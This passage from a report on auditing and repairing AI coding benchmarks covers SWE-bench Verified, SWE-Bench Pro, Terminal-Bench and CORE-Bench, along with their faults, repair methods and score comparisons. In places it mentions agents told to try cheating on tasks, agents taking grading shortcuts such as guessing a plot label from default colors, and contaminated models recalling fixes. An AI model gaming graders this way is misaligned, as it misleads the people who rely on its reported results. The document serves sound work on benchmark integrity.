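Many faults remained after three hours of review. Buchanan and colleagues later found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, although nine of these had problems because outside software changed after the benchmark was built, which no earlier check could have caught. The more elaborate process for version 3.0 also missed some faults, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks that were flaky or badly specified, about a quarter of the 74 in the first release of version 3.0.

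Forty hours of work probably leave fewer faults, but FrontierCode's tasks are private, so there is no comparable outside count of their faults to confirm this.

### What a small team should do first

Incident-Arena shows which checks are feasible for a benchmark of 20 tasks. Fu and colleagues required the reference solution to pass and a no-op, which changes nothing, to fail on every task. They also had some agents try to cheat and others look for flaws that would make a task unfair.

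A team with about a day per task should start by running the reference solution and the no-op. This usually takes minutes, and the team can learn little from other checks until the reference solution passes and the no-op fails. The repeated runs can be left overnight. The team should then write one correct solution with a different design, and three or four near-misses that break the most important requirements.

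After that, a strong model can attempt the task five times, and the author should read all five runs, including those that passed. Finally, a colleague who hasn't seen the tests can read the prompt, list what a correct solution must do, and compare the list with the verifier.

If time is short, a language model can write the near-misses, since running them is a quick way to tell whether they are useful. The alternative solution should come from a person or model that has not seen the reference solution, because anyone who has seen it is likely to copy its design. A 35-point rubric and an automated search for exploits can wait until the benchmark accepts tasks from many outside contributors.

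## Auditing and repairing a published benchmark

Most coding benchmarks were published without the checks just described, and even careful checks miss some faults. Repairs are harder after release because companies have already reported scores on the benchmark and every repair changes what later scores mean. Maintainers first have to find out how many tasks are faulty, then decide which to repair and which to drop.

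### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
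| Tests check features the prompt doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% is a share of the often-failed tasks. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Tests that reject correct code are probably rarer among the unaudited tasks. Weak tests may not be, since they make a task easier to pass and so rarely show up in a sample of failures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats the audit as good evidence of how grading goes wrong, but notes that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

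Sampling tasks that models had failed suited OpenAI's purpose, which was to find out why scores had stopped rising. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The limit isn't strict, because contaminated models can pass some of these tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The February article recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, mainly because contamination seemed rarer and milder there. By July, OpenAI had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation.

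An automated filter first examined the prompts, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two reviews of the flagged tasks then ran in parallel. In one, AI agents with access to each repository ran tests and studied the failed attempts several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming a first opinion from the prompt, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

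The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Much of the difference seems to come from weak tests. Weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agents' figure was 4.1% (about 30). The agents may have missed some because they relied partly on failed attempts, and a weak test rarely makes a correct or nearly correct attempt fail. The two reviews also sorted faults differently. Their categories overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents flagged, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels.

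OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative. The engineers may also have been too strict, since they reviewed only tasks that a filter had already flagged as suspect. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a sound task broken. It would also have helped to check the filter, because neither review covered the 445 tasks it passed. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts and assumes that the filter missed few broken tasks.

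OpenAI did not name another benchmark to use instead. It called for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### How SWE-Bench Pro V2 found its faults

Dan and colleagues set out to repair SWE-Bench Pro. In an early round, an automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised them in batches. Two further audits then looked for what was left:

- **The artifact audit** compared each prompt with the tests and the reference solution without running anything. A language model did the comparison and a person reviewed its flags. It flagged 161 tasks.
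- **The failure audit** ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two scaffolds. A language model read every failed run and judged whether the model or the task was at fault. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the artifact audit had missed.

Together they flagged 200 tasks. The match with OpenAI's 200 appears to be a coincidence, since the methods differed and engineers had already revised many of the tasks.

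Twenty-three engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, then spent 404 hours checking the flags, about two hours per flagged task. For each claim, they recorded whether it was true and cited the line that proved it. Of the 200 flagged tasks, 68 were edited, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were removed. A final review of the whole set brought the number of repaired tasks to 391.

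| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives away test or solution details | 18 | 4 |
| The prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the prompt doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The verifier or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

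Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but not all of them were broken. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, such as a script that now runs fewer unnecessary tests. The 15 miscellaneous repairs fixed no defect. The first four categories, which concern the match between prompt and tests, contain 212 of the 731 tasks (29%). That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams may not have counted the same tasks.

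The engineers' work was necessary because automated audits raise many false alarms, and on 45 tasks the engineers found no basis for the flag. Buchanan and colleagues report similar limits for the agents that helped them repair Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their figures of 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall imply that the agents flagged about 35 of the 89 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. The recall may be overstated, since the agents had helped decide which tasks needed repair.

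### Blind re-implementation

A person who edits a prompt already knows what the tests expect, and so is badly placed to judge whether the new wording is sufficient. Dan and colleagues had somebody else try it:

1. An engineer confirms the fault and edits the part of the prompt that caused it.
2. A second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, receives the edited prompt.
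3. The second engineer writes a solution from that text.
4. The hidden tests run on the new solution.
5. The edit goes into the benchmark only if the solution passes.

In the backup task, suppose the first engineer adds a rule for invalid values of N but forgets to say that an archive's name determines its age. A second engineer who uses file timestamps instead will fail the tests, which reveals the missing sentence.

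One engineer's success is limited evidence that a prompt is sound. If 60% of engineers would read an ambiguous prompt the way the tests require, it will pass this check 60% of the time. Requiring three independent engineers to succeed lowers that to 22% (0.6³), at three times the cost. The method also can't detect weak tests or a prompt that gives away the solution, because both make the second engineer's job easier.

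A cheaper alternative is to have models attempt the repaired task. But unlike an engineer who hasn't seen the project's fix, a model that saw it in training may recall a detail the task still omits and pass anyway.

### Changing the prompt, changing the tests or discarding the task

Suppose a test for the backup task requires the error message "N must be at least 1", but the prompt asks only for an error. The maintainers could add the message to the prompt, stop checking the wording in the test, or discard the task.

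Dan and colleagues would add the message. Most of their 119 repairs for unstated requirements are short additions like this, giving an exact value, text, order or function signature that the tests already enforced. They never edited a test to agree with a prompt, and they normally discarded a task if its tests were at fault, reasoning that weakening a test "changes what the benchmark measures".

Buchanan and colleagues changed the tests more often than the prompts. They argue that stating in the prompt what the grader expects gives the agent part of the solution, while loosening the grader keeps the task as hard as its author intended. In an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AI company Z.ai had edited the prompts of 11 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the same 11 but adopted Z.ai's fix for only four. On two tasks that ask for a program valid in two programming languages at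 once, they changed only the tests, and the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on one and from 5% to 67% on the other.

They did not apply this preference everywhere. The verifier for a task about speeding up a database query required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical. They kept the check and added this requirement to the prompt.

The choice seems to depend on whether the missing detail matters to a user. A restriction on changing somebody's database matters, so it belongs in the prompt. The wording of an error message usually doesn't, so the test should ignore it. Dan and colleagues' rule requires less judgment and prevents maintainers from loosening tests until models pass, but it makes prompts longer and removes more tasks from the benchmark.

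Changing the tests rather than the prompt also lets maintainers regrade stored submissions. A new prompt may lead models to write different code, so the models have to run again. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, gives examples of both loosening and broadening tests. In one task, the old tests required the program to convert one form of text into another, in addition to the requested behavior. With looser tests, three patches by a Claude Opus model passed. In another task, the old tests covered only some of the error types that the prompt required, and broader tests rejected a patch that had passed the old ones.

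As with the tests that researchers added to SWE-bench Verified, maintainers need to check that stricter tests still accept correct code.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the other repair of SWE-Bench Pro, made different choices. By Dan and colleagues' account, the two compare as follows:

| | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | SWE-Bench Pro Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search for faults began | All 731 tasks | Public issue reports and outside audits |
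| Result | 391 tasks repaired, 89 discarded | 102 tasks refined |
| Changing a hidden test to fit the prompt | Never | Apparently allowed |
| Check on a repaired prompt | A second engineer solves the task | Models attempt the task |

Starting an audit from reported faults takes less work, but people mostly report tasks that frustrated them, so the reports probably miss most tests that accept wrong code.

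### What discarding tasks does to coverage

The 89 discarded tasks, 12% of SWE-Bench Pro, were not a random sample. Of these, 33 had tests that missed part of the change or checked the wrong things, and 22 had tests that relied on unstated requirements. The remaining tasks are therefore weighted towards changes that the projects' own tests covered well and that a prompt can describe without giving away the solution. Refactoring and changes to internal design may fit that description less often than new commands or corrected outputs.

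OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified entirely by removing tasks from SWE-bench. Three reviewers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. This rule is deliberately strict, so it can also discard many sound tasks. If each reviewer independently objects to a sound task 20% of the time, the rule discards 49% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.8³).

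About 22% of the original tasks would have taken an experienced engineer more than an hour. Only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (9%) would take that long, even though OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could. Screening had removed a disproportionate share of the longer tasks, perhaps because a bigger change makes a mismatch between the prompt and the tests more likely.

GPT-4o's score with the best scaffold rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the screened set. The easier mix of tasks explains only part of that rise, since scores also rose among tasks estimated to take a similar amount of time.

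Nobody knows how models would do on fair versions of the 89 tasks missing from SWE-Bench Pro V2, but including them could lower scores. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks. If it also solved 80% of the missing 89 once they were repaired, its score on all 731 would be about 97%, and if it solved half of them, about 93%. Maintainers who discard tasks should publish the project, language and size of each one, and preferably write replacements of the same kind.

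### Faults that only strong models reveal

A weak model can fail a task before it reaches the faulty part. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* using CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks each require an agent to reproduce a result from a published paper by running the paper's code. Early agents often failed because they couldn't install compatible versions of the required software, so they never got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject, or to find a shortcut.

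Once agents scored near the maximum, Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search the run logs for suspicious cases. They also read the log of every failure themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 were affected.

In one task, the agent had to identify which line in a plot had the highest value at a certain point. The code had given the same answer three times during task construction. Later, several agents failed without making any visible mistake, and two more runs of the code showed that the answer varied. Another task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess it without running the paper's code, because the plotting software assigns colors in a fixed default order.

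Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 by the original method, leaving 39 tasks. The additions limited the loss of coverage, but the mix of fields still changed. Computer science fell from 18 tasks to 13, while medical science rose from 13 to 16.

The repairs to Terminal-Bench show the same dependence on ability. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were rated hard, and the repairs helped strong agents most. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents, and the two weakest scored slightly lower after the repairs. An audit with weak models can therefore miss flaws that stronger models would reveal, so maintainers need to repeat it as models improve.

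### Reading the repaired scores

These are some of the results on SWE-Bench Pro V2, all under the restricted network access and clean-container grading described earlier:

| Model | Scaffold | Score on 642 tasks | 95% interval | Score on 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6% | 92.2% |
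| GPT-6-Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 87.3–92.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6% | 52.9% |

The intervals show how far a score might differ if the tasks were another random draw of the same kind. Dan and colleagues use the Wilson interval. For a score p̂ on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

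[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

A score can't exceed 100%, so near that limit this interval correctly extends further down than up. It doesn't account for errors in the tests or the effects of contamination.

Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six. Even if they failed entirely different tasks, ten coin tosses would often split six to four, so the scores don't show which model is better. The gap of about 12 points between Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 is far too large to be explained by chance.

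The Hard tasks separate the models more, partly because of how Dan and colleagues chose them. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, and experts then removed three of the 54 candidates. A model whose failures helped select the tasks will tend to score lower on them than on new tasks of equal difficulty. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about the same on the other 591 tasks, but solved 46 and 30 of the Hard tasks, respectively.

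Dan and colleagues screened for faulty tasks by confirming that every Hard task's reference solution passes and that at least one model solved the task. The Hard set has only 51 tasks, so each counts for about two percentage points. The same formula gives an interval from about 90% to nearly 100% for Opus 5's score of 98.0%, so the Hard set doesn't distinguish the leading systems either.

Each score depends on the model, the scaffold and the limits set for the run. Gemini reached the 50-minute time limit in 78 runs and still passed 65 of them. If the other 13 had passed with more time, Gemini would have matched GPT-6-Astra's 96.9%.

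Dan and colleagues ran three other models in three scaffolds each to measure the effect of the scaffold. Scores varied by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling, which ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Kimi K3's token use varied more than its accuracy, from 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold to 2.6 million in another.

Scaffolds mattered much more on the repaired CORE-Bench. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so there is no single best scaffold that would make comparisons between models fair. Updating a scaffold can also change the result, as GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one.

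When the best systems score almost 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer rank them by accuracy, and developers usually replace it. Nadgir and colleagues argue against replacing it automatically. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Dan and colleagues add that a set of solvable, correctly graded tasks is useful for testing new versions of an agent, since a failure on a task that every recent system solves probably means something has broken. Developers still need new tasks to find out which leading model can solve harder problems.

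### Comparing scores across versions

The best score OpenAI cited for the original SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, and the best on V2 is 99.4%. The 19-point difference reflects several changes. The models are different, 89 tasks were removed, and clearer prompts and better verifiers allow more correct work to pass. Blocking the network has the opposite effect, lowering scores because models can no longer copy fixes. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired prompts, every configuration tested on the original version had failed the same 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

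Running the same agents on both versions removes the effect of newer models. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. The two rankings were very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The line that best fits the scores is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

which would turn 60% into 64.5%. But this line is a poor way to convert an individual score. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than seven points above it and rose three places. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, more than the gap between many neighboring models.

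Repairs can also lower scores. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken environment had left the verifier without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted incorrect work. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if they come from different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and Epoch AI used 484, usually because the remaining tasks didn't run reliably. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved.

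Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases that freeze the exact content of every task, with a public record of each change. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants leaderboards to publish their audit results, the hidden requirements in their tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-Bench Pro, the second score could cover the tasks whose only change in V2 was the shared grading software. Running one older model on both full versions would show how much of a rise in scores came from the repairs.
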